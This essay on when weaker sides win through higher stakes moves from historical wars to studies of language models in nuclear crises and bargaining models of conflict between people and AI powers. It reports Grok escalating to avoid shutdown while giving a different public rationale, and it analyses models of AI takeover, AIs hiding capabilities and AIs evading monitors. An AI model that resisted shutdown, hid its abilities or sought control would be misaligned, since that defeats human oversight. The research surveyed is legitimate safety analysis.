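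The government enlarged its army and attacked on several fronts, while its navy sank the ships that brought the Tigers weapons. The army took Kilinochchi, the Tigers' administrative centre, in January 2009 and drove them, with hundreds of thousands of civilians, into a shrinking strip of coast. It shelled areas that the government had declared safe, and the Tigers shot people who tried to leave. A panel appointed by the United Nations secretary-general later reported that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died. The government kept most journalists away and rejected foreign calls for a ceasefire. By the end of May almost all the Tigers' leaders were dead.

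The Tigers had shown for 25 years that they would accept heavy losses. Some carried cyanide capsules to avoid capture. By 2009 they had no refuge, no supplies and an opponent that would not stop, so their willingness to die could no longer win them anything.

### The American campaign against the Houthis, March–May 2025

The Houthis are an armed movement that controls Yemen's capital and much of its north-west. They began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, saying they were acting in support of the Palestinians in Gaza, and paused when a ceasefire began there in January 2025. On 11 March they announced that they would resume attacks on Israeli ships. Four days later the United States began bombing the Houthis.

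President Trump wanted to end the attacks on shipping and said the Houthis would be "completely annihilated". His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked for much less. He said the campaign would end once the Houthis stopped shooting at American ships and drones.

American forces hit more than 800 targets in six weeks. The strikes had killed 500 to 600 Houthi fighters by 22 April, according to American and Yemeni government estimates. Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, estimated that the strikes killed 224 civilians. One attack on a fuel port killed at least 80 people, and another killed 68 African migrants in a detention centre. The Houthis shot down seven American drones, and the United States lost two carrier-based fighter jets in accidents. The first month reportedly cost the United States about $1 billion.

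On 6 May the two sides accepted a truce that Oman had brokered. The United States stopped bombing, and the Houthis agreed to stop attacking American vessels. The Houthis said the truce did not apply to Israel. They kept their territory and most of their ability to fire missiles, and in July they sank two merchant ships.

Trump said that the Houthis had capitulated, and the Houthis said that the United States had backed down. The United States did get what Hegseth had asked for. But the Houthis had not attacked any ships between the January ceasefire and the start of the bombing, so this roughly restored the situation of early March. The United States did not secure safe passage for all ships or annihilate the Houthis. The Houthis gave up attacks on American ships, which mattered less to them than their fight with Israel.

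The American stake was fairly small, since most merchant ships could sail around Africa and few of them were American. The Houthis had already survived years of Saudi-led bombing and had weapons hidden in the mountains. The American commander in the region reportedly proposed a campaign of eight to ten months, but Trump wanted results within 30 days. This impatience made him much easier to outlast than the Sri Lankan army.

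The Houthis also did not face an invasion. The United States was careless with civilian lives in some of its strikes, but it sent no ground troops and used only a small part of its power. The truce shows that the Houthis could withstand seven weeks of bombing, but not how they would have fared against an opponent determined to remove them.

### Greenland in 2026

Trump tried to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, and called American ownership an absolute necessity. In January 2026 he refused to rule out force and threatened tariffs on several European countries unless Denmark gave up the island. Greenlanders risked having others decide their political future, and neither they nor the Danes could have held off an American invasion.

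On 21 January Trump ruled out force and then dropped the tariff threat. The *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, which Denmark, Greenland and the United States signed in September, reaffirmed Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States may expand its existing base and establish defence areas at two more sites. It can propose others, subject to consultations about the details. According to ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026), the agreement has no end date and bars states outside NATO from setting up military installations. If Greenland becomes independent, it must stay in NATO and take over Denmark's obligations.

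Both sides presented the deal as a success. The Irish Times' *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory's sovereignty* (2026) reports that Trump described it as "permanent control" over the island's security, while the Danish and Greenlandic governments denied giving up any sovereignty. Inquisitr's *Denmark's parliament backs US-Greenland security pact 109-0* (2026) reports that their parliaments approved it in November with no votes against. The weaker side kept its sovereignty, which it cared about most, and in return granted military access, some of which the United States already had under a 1951 agreement.

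Danish and Greenlandic resolve was only one obstacle to annexation. Eight NATO allies sent troops to the island, European politicians suspended work on a trade agreement, and members of Congress from both parties objected. In a YouGov poll, 8 percent of Americans supported an invasion and 73 percent opposed one. Any of these may have mattered more than the resolve of 57,000 Greenlanders. As in Iceland's fishing disputes, the weaker side had allies whose goodwill the stronger side also needed.

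The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 would be a harder test. *Iran and the US say a Strait of Hormuz deal is close* (Becatoros, Magdy and Superville, 2026) reported in August that the United States had neither toppled Iran's government nor ended its nuclear programme. But the war is still going on, so nobody can yet say which side will give way.

### Four conditions for weak-side success

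These cases suggest that high stakes are most likely to help a weaker side when it can survive and keep harming its opponent, and when that opponent has only a limited stake and restrains its use of force.

| Weaker side | Could survive | Could keep imposing costs | Opponent's stake limited | Opponent restrained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melos, 416 BC | No | No | No | No | Destroyed |
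| Murids, 1830–59 | For 29 years | Until the late 1850s | No | No | Lost independence |
| Boers, 1899–1902 | For 2½ years | Yes, but less and less | No | No | Lost independence, won some terms |
| Tamil Tigers against India, 1987–90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | India withdrew |
| Chechens, 1994–96 | Yes | Yes | Disputable | No | Russia withdrew |
| Tamil Tigers against Sri Lanka, 2006–09 | No | Less and less | No | No | Destroyed |
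| Houthis, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely | Favourable truce |
| Greenland and Denmark, 2026 | Not tested | Mainly through allies | Disputable | Yes | Kept sovereignty, gave access |

In all four of the weaker side's defeats, the stronger side had a high stake and also fought without restraint. The two probably go together because a government that thinks its own future is in danger will do things it would not do for a minor interest. We therefore cannot tell from these defeats which one caused them. The Chechen war of 1994–96 and the Soviet war in Afghanistan separate the two to some extent. Russia used great violence in Chechnya and still left, and Cassidy counts close to 14,000 Soviet dead in Afghanistan before the withdrawal. Brutality seems to work best for a side that is also prepared to stay, as Britain was in South Africa but France, in the end, was not in Algeria.

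Those two wars also show that the opponent's restraint is not strictly necessary. The four conditions together are not sufficient either. The IRA's campaign in Northern Ireland arguably met all four, since Britain had less to lose than the people living there and used far less force than it could have, but Britain never left. Britain's stake may not have been limited, because most people in Northern Ireland wanted it to stay, but the same kind of argument could explain away almost any counterexample.

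Melos disproves the claim that the side with more at stake always wins, provided that the Melians had more at stake than the Athenians, which is hard to doubt. It does not disprove the weaker claim that higher stakes improve a side's chances. If higher stakes raised the chance of winning from 10 percent to 30 percent, seven in ten of the sides with more at stake would still lose.

Establishing a rule would take much more evidence than these cases provide. Four conditions, each present or absent, make 16 combinations. These cases cover only a few of them, and every defeat falls in or near the same one. The cases are also famous because of how they ended. Judging the stronger side's stake after the event risks circular reasoning too. If India had fought on in Sri Lanka for another ten years and won, historians would probably now say that its stake had been vital, because a Tamil state across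 the strait might have encouraged separatism among its own Tamils.

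## Experiments on resolve, low-casualty force and language models in crises

Russia's government, press and army all changed between its wars in the Caucasus in the 1850s and the 1990s, so comparing the two wars cannot isolate the effect of any one change. Experiments can vary one factor at a time, but their participants don't risk losing a son or their country, as people in a real war do.

### Stakes and traits in a costly intervention

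Kertzer used a laboratory experiment and a nationally representative survey of Americans to test his idea that resolve comes from a combination of stakes and traits. The appendix to *Resolve, Time, and Risk* gives results for 317 people who considered a military intervention, of whom 220 initially chose to intervene and 97 to stay out. Kertzer varied the casualties and the damage that backing down would do to the country's reputation, and measured how soon people wanted to withdraw.

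In the analysis of 289 people that includes personal traits, casualties raised the rate of withdrawal by 25 percent, and the threat to reputation lowered it by 21 percent. Both estimates are imprecise. Within the margin of error, the increase from casualties could be anywhere from almost nothing to 56 percent.

Patient people held out longer. The estimated difference is 64 percent between someone who places no value on the future and someone who values it as much as the present. For two people a fifth of that distance apart, the difference is about 18 percent, close to the effect of the threat to reputation. People with moderate attitudes to risk seem to have withdrawn soonest, while the most cautious and the most daring stayed longer, perhaps because leaving a war is also risky. Political party mattered more than any of these, and people at one end of the party scale withdrew at 3.7 times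 the rate of people at the other.

Kertzer concludes that traits are especially important. If he is right, two governments with equally small stakes in a distant war may withdraw at very different times because their voters have different traits, and the weaker side cannot tell from the stakes alone how long it must hold out.

Like most voters in a country that sends volunteers to fight abroad, the people in these experiments suffered no losses. The results are therefore a fair guide to opinion in the stronger state, but not in the weaker one.

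Kertzer also studied how 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament judged other countries' resolve. Nearly two-thirds had served on its foreign affairs and defence committee. Their judgments were very similar to those of the ordinary citizens in his earlier experiments, who treated stakes as one cue among several. This makes it more likely that real governments consider a weaker state's stakes, although the politicians were judging invented countries and would lose nothing by misjudging them.

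### Force without casualties

If casualties make people want to withdraw, uncrewed weapons should make them more willing to start a war and to continue it. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* uses survey experiments on Americans to test this expectation, which had rested mostly on anecdotes, a few opinion polls and speculation.

One difficulty for such surveys is that people know little about the weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, surveyed 2,148 American adults in November 2015 and gave them a random selection from seven scenarios with different trade-offs. CNAS (2016) reports that most could not pick out the armed, uncrewed aircraft from a list of names. People may react when a survey tells them that a strike puts no pilot at risk, but they may never notice that fact in the news. Public support for a real drone campaign may depend less on the aircraft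 than on whether any American troops die.

An opponent might well also be more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, since doing so would kill nobody and could bring a milder response. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* describes another survey experiment, which asked experts and the public whether this is so. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

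Drones also let governments threaten force with little sacrifice. Such threats are usually thought to be weak evidence of resolve, a view Pfundstein Chamberlain applied to American threats. Zegart (2014) argued that drone threats might instead coerce better than sending ground troops, because a government that loses no soldiers can keep fighting for years, and the target knows it. According to Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, Zegart expects such threats to work best against states and groups that have no drones of their own. Zegart also surveyed 259 foreign military officers and concluded that signals that require sacrifice are less credible than theorists had assumed.

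The earlier bargaining model supports part of this argument. In the reservoir dispute, the large state with a stake of 10 would accept as little as 0.40 of the water, because a war would cost it 5. If drones cut that cost to 0.5, it would care no more about the reservoir but would accept nothing below 0.85. That is the same limit it would have with a stake of 100 and the original cost, so the small state would find it just as hard to win concessions. An AI power's forces might be made up entirely of machines, which would be an extreme case.

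But the large state can win with drones alone only if they can do enough harm. If the small state could shelter from them and keep control of the dam, the large state would have to send soldiers or give up, and its willingness to fly drones would not show which it would choose. The usual view still holds in that case. The American campaign against the Houthis put no ground troops at risk, yet Trump ended it after seven weeks. Money, time and the lack of a clear result can wear a government down even when its soldiers are safe.

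In the abstract quoted in Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), Grieco and Hutto argue that armed drones can do serious harm to terrorist groups but make it harder to communicate clear threats and the assurances of restraint that coercion also requires. They conclude that drones are "poor instruments of coercion in counterterrorism". Because drones can stay overhead cheaply, the threat of a strike is more credible but a promise of restraint is less so, and a militant who expects to be struck whatever he does has no reason to give in.

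### Language models as leaders of nuclear powers

Since 2024, researchers have also run crisis simulations in which large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make the decisions. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), found that all five models tested escalated in some form, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

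In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which their makers have since replaced with stronger models. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two models led invented nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each turn, both models predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

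No model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was returning all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Claude used them in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Of 285 explicit conditional threats, only 27 percent led to a less aggressive move by the opponent on the next turn.

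These models look extraordinarily resolved, but the scoring rewarded them for it. Each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had chosen the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded would normally lose ground, and it earned nothing for preventing simulated deaths. Payne infers that power is useless without the will to use it, because GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear force in games without a deadline but lost every one against the other models. The scoring weakens this inference, since the conclusion is almost built into a game that gives territory to the side that escalates further.

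*Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between two models, shows how much such rules matter. Under its later rules, 28 of 36 matches ended in a nuclear victory, 4 in conquest, 3 in an ultimatum and 1 in peace. Every winner used nuclear weapons in 18 earlier matches, when bases were harder to destroy.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, challenge Payne's result more directly. They gave models a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. When the models set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the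 difference from Payne's games. Still, their result makes it hard to treat refusal to concede as a fixed trait of language models.

### Whether the stakes changed the models' play

Payne's scenarios gave the players different things to lose. Claude and Gemini escalated about as much on average in the scenarios with deadlines as in those without, but GPT-5.2's escalation differed greatly between the two. The table shows the highest level GPT-5.2 reached in each type of scenario, on a scale where 100 is all-out conventional war, 450 is a tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 is full nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers.

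| Scenario | What the country could lose | Deadline | GPT-5.2's highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | Its allies' confidence | None | 125–250 |
| Power transition | Its standing among the powers | None | 175–450 |
| Resource race | Vital mineral deposits | 15 turns | 450–725 |
| Standoff | Territory important to its security | 12 turns | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | Its government and independence | 20 turns | 725–1,000 |
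| First strike | Its existence | 15 turns | 950–1,000 |

The deadline seems to have affected GPT-5.2's choices more than the stakes did. It used nuclear weapons over mineral deposits when the game was about to end, reasoning that "there is no future turn to recover". Both of its scores of 1,000 came from simulated accidents, which raised choices of 725 and 950, so its deliberate choices went no higher when its country's existence was in danger than in a standoff over territory. But it played only two games in each scenario with a deadline, and Payne never tested the same stakes with and without one. The wording may also have influenced it, since players in the first-strike scenario were told that success required decisive nuclear action.

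Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, isolated the effect of knowing when a game will end. Four models played 320 games in which each player repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing. A player did best by attacking an opponent that held back, but both did better if neither attacked than if both did. When two players did not know how long the game would last, 65 percent of games ended in an attack, compared with 100 percent when they knew it would last ten rounds. Restraint in the last round earns no future reward, so each player expects an attack then and has reason to attack a round earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. When the players did not know the game's length, letting them exchange messages reduced the share of games ending in an attack from 65 to 42.5 percent.

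*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of stakes alone. As part of a larger study with about 380,000 answers, it asked eight models to recommend one of five responses in 76 nuclear crises. Some versions added a sentence saying that the country's survival was in danger and another raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the second sentence mentioned a strategic strike, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The three small increases may come from the mention of a strike rather than the threat to survival, because the two sentences always appeared together.

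Naming a different country had a larger effect. The models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. The models recommended actually using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers. In Payne's games, where models had to win over many turns, nuclear use was nearly universal. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases.

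Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, varied whether the model's side was losing, level or ahead. Nine models advised a country that could destroy its opponent without fear of retaliation and whose leaders expected to win. Asked in English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs when its side was losing and never when it was level or ahead. GPT-5.2 launched every time in all three positions. Five of the nine models launched in at least 79 percent of English runs in each position.

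The language of the question could matter as much as the position. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese runs. A human leader's resolve might also vary with how an adviser words the question, but it would be surprising if translation changed it this much.

Such results make it risky to use the models as stand-ins for people. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that could mirror human decisions would capture how strange people are. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended wargames should be used today to test the models themselves. Such tests are also more useful for studying human leverage over AI, but only if the models' play reveals something about how they would act on their own behalf.

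### When the model has something to lose

A model playing a president loses nothing if the president's country is destroyed. It may be reproducing how leaders behave in books and strategic writing, and it could act quite differently if it were pursuing its own aim. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test published on a personal blog, comes closer to the situation of a model pursuing its own aim.

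Fitoussi told five models that each was an AI system managing a crisis for a government after a minor naval incident. They could protest diplomatically or escalate, which would raise the risk of war to 10 percent. All five protested every time. Fitoussi then added that if the system chose restraint again, parliament would permanently shut it down that night and replace it with equally competent human diplomats. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs. Kimi escalated in 2 of 120, and Claude, GPT and Mistral never did. Grok kept escalating when the risk of war rose to 60 percent.

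Unlike any of the larger studies, the experiment changed only what the system itself would lose. Staying in command came up in Grok's private reasoning in 93 percent of cases, while its public explanations were about the danger of removing AI oversight. An opponent that heard only the public explanation would misjudge what Grok was trying to protect, and therefore what would make it back down.

The shutdown was part of a story, and Grok may have been playing a familiar fictional character, the machine that wants to survive. The other models' restraint is just as hard to interpret, because developers can train a model to accept shutdown in an obvious test, and that doesn't show how it would act elsewhere. If the differences did carry over to real situations, two AI systems facing the same loss could take very different risks to avoid it, and people bargaining with them could not infer their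 resolve from what they stood to lose.

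## Models of bargaining between people and AI systems

The hope that people could get leverage over an AI power by having more to lose amounts to a short argument:

1. In a conflict with an AI power, people would have their survival at stake.
2. The AI power would gain little by subduing them.
3. The side that cares less gives way.
4. People could therefore get tolerable terms.

It is easy to agree that people would have their survival at stake, but less clear that an AI power would gain so little. Even if both are true, the argument also assumes that the side that cares less gives way, which bargaining models don't support as a general rule. In Fearon's model, a side with a small stake makes large concessions only if fighting would do it a lot of harm relative to that stake.

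### What a near-certain winner would concede

Suppose an AI power would win a war with probability 0.99, and the war would cost it a thousandth of what the prize is worth to it. By Fearon's formula, it would accept no less than 0.99 − 0.001, or 98.9 percent, of the prize. If it valued the prize a tenth as much and the war cost it the same, its cost-to-stake ratio would rise to 0.01 and it would accept as little as 98 percent. People could then get at most 2 percent, up from 1.1 percent.

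| Value of the prize to the AI | Cost of war to the AI | Least the AI would accept | Most people could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0 | 99% | 1% |

The AI's indifference helps people only in proportion to the losses it would suffer in a war. If better weapons cut those losses to a tenth, people would lose everything they had gained from its caring a tenth as much. If war caused it no losses, it would demand 99 percent however little it cared.

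As with the small state and its reservoir, even a very high stake can guarantee people a share no larger than their chance of winning, which is 1 percent here, and it may guarantee them less. If a settlement would leave people poor but alive and a war would probably kill them, they should take the settlement, as the Melians had reason to do. Fighting would leave them no worse off only if the terms would kill them anyway. People whose survival is at stake therefore have reason to refuse terms they could not live on but to accept almost any others.

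If the AI is certain to win, people can get by bargaining at most what the AI would lose by fighting. If a war would use up 0.1 percent of the prize, they can get at most 0.1 percent of it.

A thousandth of the sun's energy is about two million times as much as reaches the Earth, so an AI that expanded into space could make people far richer than they are now while giving up very little. But at first most of the available resources would be on the Earth, where people need much more than a thousandth. Eight billion people living at the population density of Bangladesh would fill about 4 percent of the world's land, and farming now takes up about a third of it. An AI trying to grow quickly would also value resources most at the start, when people could least spare them. People might do better to accept little now in return for a small part of a much larger total later, but they would then depend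 on the AI to keep its promise after it had become much stronger.

### Why near equals might fail to reach a deal

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) argues that promises of this kind would be especially hard to trust. He applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. In his version, the two sides divide one pool of resources, and a war would destroy a fixed fraction of it.

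In this model, how much is at stake for people does not affect the share of the pot they would accept. If they valued the pot ten times as much, the loss of the part that a war destroyed would also matter ten times as much to them.

Goldstein thinks the two sides may well disagree about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of the pot, and the AI puts its chance of winning at 70 percent while people put it at 20 percent. The AI then expects 70 percent of the remaining 80, or 56 percent of the pot, and people expect 64 percent. No split can give both sides what they expect. If people accepted the AI's estimate, they would expect only 24 percent, and the two sides could settle.

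Such disagreements are likely for several reasons. An AI's benchmark scores can't be converted into its chance of winning a war, and no earlier war of this kind offers evidence. Even an AI's developers have little insight into how it will pursue its goals. The two sides may also analyze the same evidence differently, and each has reason to bluff. Goldstein adds that many people may continue to think of AI systems as tools. Someone who assumes that a tool can't fight back will put the human chance of victory at 100 percent and see no reason to negotiate.

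The commitment problem could be even worse with AI. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers give them more data and computing power, and they increasingly help to build their successors. People would be like the small state watching its neighbour build an air base. They might attack while they still had a chance, and an AI that expected this might attack first. Some concessions would also shift the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would make an AI weaker, and winning the right to improve itself would make it stronger, so a compromise on either is hard to find.

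A war between people and an AI might also be hard to limit once it began. States at war often observe limits that both sides can recognise, such as a river or a ban on poison gas, and they spare each other's civilians partly to protect their own. An AI might have no cities or civilians. In that case, people would have nothing equivalent to spare in return for the safety of their own cities, and having more to lose would simply be a disadvantage.

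Goldstein proposes better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, trade between people and AIs, and even a territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica. These remedies may reduce the danger, though the paper does not estimate by how much. It also sets aside AIs vastly stronger than people, the case in which people would most need the hopeful argument to be true. It compares that case to humans stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power grows.

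### Whether a peaceful deal would leave people better off

A deal that avoids war could still be a bad one. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (November 2026), Mohseni compares peaceful agreements with life before AI. Biologists use "mutualism" to mean a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni examines whether mutual need could sustain such a relationship between people and AI systems, even if the AI did not care about people.

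The model divides one unit of resources between the human and AI populations. The table shows how each of the model's main variables affects the human share when the AI doesn't care about people and the other variables stay fixed.

| Variable | What it measures | Effect of an increase on the human share |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the AI produces from each unit of resources | None |
| Independence | The fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without people | Never raises it |
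| The AI's bargaining power | Its advantages in patience, speed and commitment | Never raises it |
| Human cost of conflict | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people lose if talks fail | Never raises it |
| The AI's cost of conflict | The fraction of its possible output that the AI loses if talks fail | Raises the most they can get |

According to the first theorem, an AI that does not care about people will give up no more than their help is worth to it plus the damage they could do. Suppose AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, so that people need a third of all resources to live as well as they did before. If the AI would lose half its productivity without people, it would give up to half the resources for their help, so people could get the third they need. If it would lose only a fifth, it would give at most a fifth for their help, and to get a third people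 would also have to threaten damage worth more than about 13 percent of its possible output.

Once the AI no longer depends on people, their only leverage is the threat of damage, which is limited, as in Fearon's model, by what the AI would lose in a conflict. Capability matters indirectly, because the same damage is a smaller share of a larger output. Damage of 10 units is a tenth of an output of 100 but a thousandth of an output of 10,000. Mohseni assumes that AI systems will become more independent as they become more capable, and that people's power to hurt them will not keep pace. Both assumptions are plausible, but the model does not prove them. People's leverage could last if they kept finding new work that AI systems could not do as well.

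Even an AI that depends heavily on people might not pay them well. With enough bargaining power, it need only give them what keeps them working or what they would have without a deal, whichever is more. Either amount could be less than they had before AI. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they will underbid each other until each gets only what it would have without a deal. Whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips, has the leverage, and the rest of humanity may see little of the benefit.

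The theorem most relevant to the hopeful argument is that greater human losses from conflict never increase the human share of resources. The same result applied to the flooded towns in the reservoir dispute. Suppose the AI would keep a fifth of its productivity without people and the two sides have equal bargaining power. If failed talks would deprive people of a fifth of their earlier welfare, they get about 47 percent of the resources in the model. If they would lose everything, they get about 30 percent, which is less than the third they need to live as well as before.

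If the AI is indifferent to human welfare, the stakes, meaning how much people value the resources, make no difference, as in Goldstein's model.

An AI that cared about people would give them resources for their own sake. Mohseni measures this care on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates how much people would need from a fully independent AI. In the example where people need a third of the resources, the minimum is about 0.35 when the AI's capability is 1 and about 0.98 when it is 100. These numbers depend on the units used to measure each side's payoffs. The rise towards 1 depends on the AI having insatiable goals, so that more capability always makes extra resources more valuable to it relative to their value to people. In simulated cases where the AI had high independence and bargaining power and people would lose a lot from conflict, the median care required was 0.98 with insatiable goals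 and 0.51 without them.

Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing from failed talks if an AI that did not need them left them alone. But such an AI could make people worse off without starting a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. America's horse and mule population fell by more than half without any war against the animals, after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

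The model's result on commitment is more encouraging. In a two-stage version, people can halt the development of more capable AI after the first stage and keep the deal they already have. They will halt if they expect the later deal to be worse for them, even when some later deal would be better for both sides. If the AI could bind itself to giving people a certain share later, it would offer enough to persuade them to continue. The more people expect to lose from later conflict, the more likely they are to halt, so higher stakes can make the threat to halt believable. But the threat works only while they can still halt, and it secures them no more than they could have kept by halting. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to bind AI systems before people lose the ability to halt development.

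People would also have to know when to stop an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI would have reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it cares about people.

One caring AI would not be enough either. If AI systems that keep more resources spread faster, those that give nothing to people will take over unless their expected penalties are at least as large as what the caring ones give away. Suppose caring systems leave people 10 percent of their resources and monitors take 30 percent from any selfish system they catch. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems, the expected penalty is 15 percent and the caring systems survive, but if they catch only a quarter, it falls to 7.5 percent and the selfish ones spread.

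### An AI that might be switched off

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, January 2026) models an AI that earns a reward of 1 in every period until people shut it down, which they do with a fixed probability each period. The AI can instead seize control, which carries a one-time penalty but lets it run forever. A discount factor measures its patience. At 0.99, a reward in the next period is worth 99 percent as much as the same reward now.

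With that patience and a 1 percent chance of shutdown each period, cooperating is worth 50.25 to the AI. Seizing control is worth 99 minus the cost, so it fights if the cost is below 48.75, or nearly 49 periods' worth of reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown, the threshold falls to 3.74. A very impatient AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would not fight even with a 50 percent chance of shutdown each period.

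Saklakov then lets people respond. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, peace is unstable, because people who understand this will try to shut it down first. If it would lose by fighting, peace is possible but not guaranteed, since people may attack an AI they wrongly suspect.

Human losses matter in the model only because they give people a reason to strike first. They don't change how much the AI would lose by fighting, so they give people no bargaining leverage. They may even weaken people's position, because the more people fear a takeover, the more likely they are to shut the AI down, and the less it has to gain by cooperating. In the example, raising the chance of shutdown from 1 to 2 percent per period cuts the value of cooperating from 50 to about 34, while the value of seizing control stays the same. If people could credibly promise never to shut the AI down, cooperating would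 be worth 100, and the AI would have no reason to fight even if it lost nothing by fighting.

The model's bleak conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If it succeeded only half the time and failure left the AI with nothing, an attempt would be worth at most 49.5 to the AI, compared with 50.25 for cooperating. The patient AI would therefore cooperate even if the attempt itself carried no penalty.

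### Paying an AI not to gamble

If a takeover might fail, whether an AI attempts one depends heavily on its attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training AI systems to prefer a small but likely payment to a lower chance of enormous resources. If the systems turned out to have unintended goals, people could then pay them to cooperate.

A risk-neutral AI with an even chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe in return for not trying. The proposal instead aims for an AI whose satisfaction from wealth, w dollars, follows this formula:

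u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The value this AI gets from money rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. It gets 0.63 from $100, 0.99995 from $1,000 and barely more from owning the universe. If it had a 50 percent chance of taking over and a 51 percent chance of receiving a promised payment, an offer of about $394, or about 10 cents a day when spread over time, would be enough for it to prefer the deal. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient ten thousand times smaller would require about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for the work of a very capable system.

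Of the models here, this model comes closest to supporting the hopeful argument that people could prevail over a stronger AI. Once the AI has a little money, it has almost nothing to gain from subduing people, and the risk of failure makes fighting unattractive. But this result depends on the AI's preferences, and its calculation ignores what people have at stake.

The payment must also be more likely than victory. If the AI from the start of this section, with its 99 percent chance of winning, had these preferences, it would settle for about $530 if it were 99.5 percent sure of being paid, but no sum would be enough if it were only 98 percent sure. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the method would fail with an AI nearly certain of victory. They hope to make deals with earlier, less confident systems and have them help with the research needed to make later ones safe.

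It is also uncertain whether developers can instil such preferences. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that leading models are only mildly cautious, though they become more cautious as the sums grow. At $10 million, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up roughly 15 percent of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk, and GPT 5.6 Sol about 8 percent. The AI in the proposal is far more cautious and would trade an even chance of owning the universe for $70 in cash.

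In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to match a written description of a risk-averse character. Two Gemma models showed the trait almost as well as they would have with the description in their prompt, while two Qwen models improved much less on the main test. The tests used hypothetical choices, and nobody can safely test the trait on a real chance to take over the world. In earlier work the paper describes, caution learned on small gambles carried over only partly to astronomically large ones.

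An AI might also doubt that people would pay. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which researchers let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, in some cases offering to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objection to the person responsible for model welfare at Anthropic, its developer, so it is hard to tell what payment, if any, would motivate such a system.

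Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick AI systems into revealing bad intentions, so the systems have reason to be wary of any offer. Higher stakes for humans could give them more reason to be wary. People who feared for their survival would gladly pay a few hundred dollars for safety, but they would also have more reason to make a false offer if it might expose a dangerous AI. Thornley and MacAskill suggest building a public record of kept promises and setting up trusts that are legally required to pay. These measures would help only if developers kept paying even when breaking a promise looked safer.

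## Whether the conditions of weak-state victories would hold against AI powers

Payment might satisfy an AI that doubted it could win, but the weaker states that prevailed usually did not buy off their opponents. They benefited from conditions that restrained the stronger side or made its war expensive. The table lists these conditions and what might replace them in a dispute with an AI power.

| Condition | Example among states | Possible counterpart with an AI power |
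|---|---|---|
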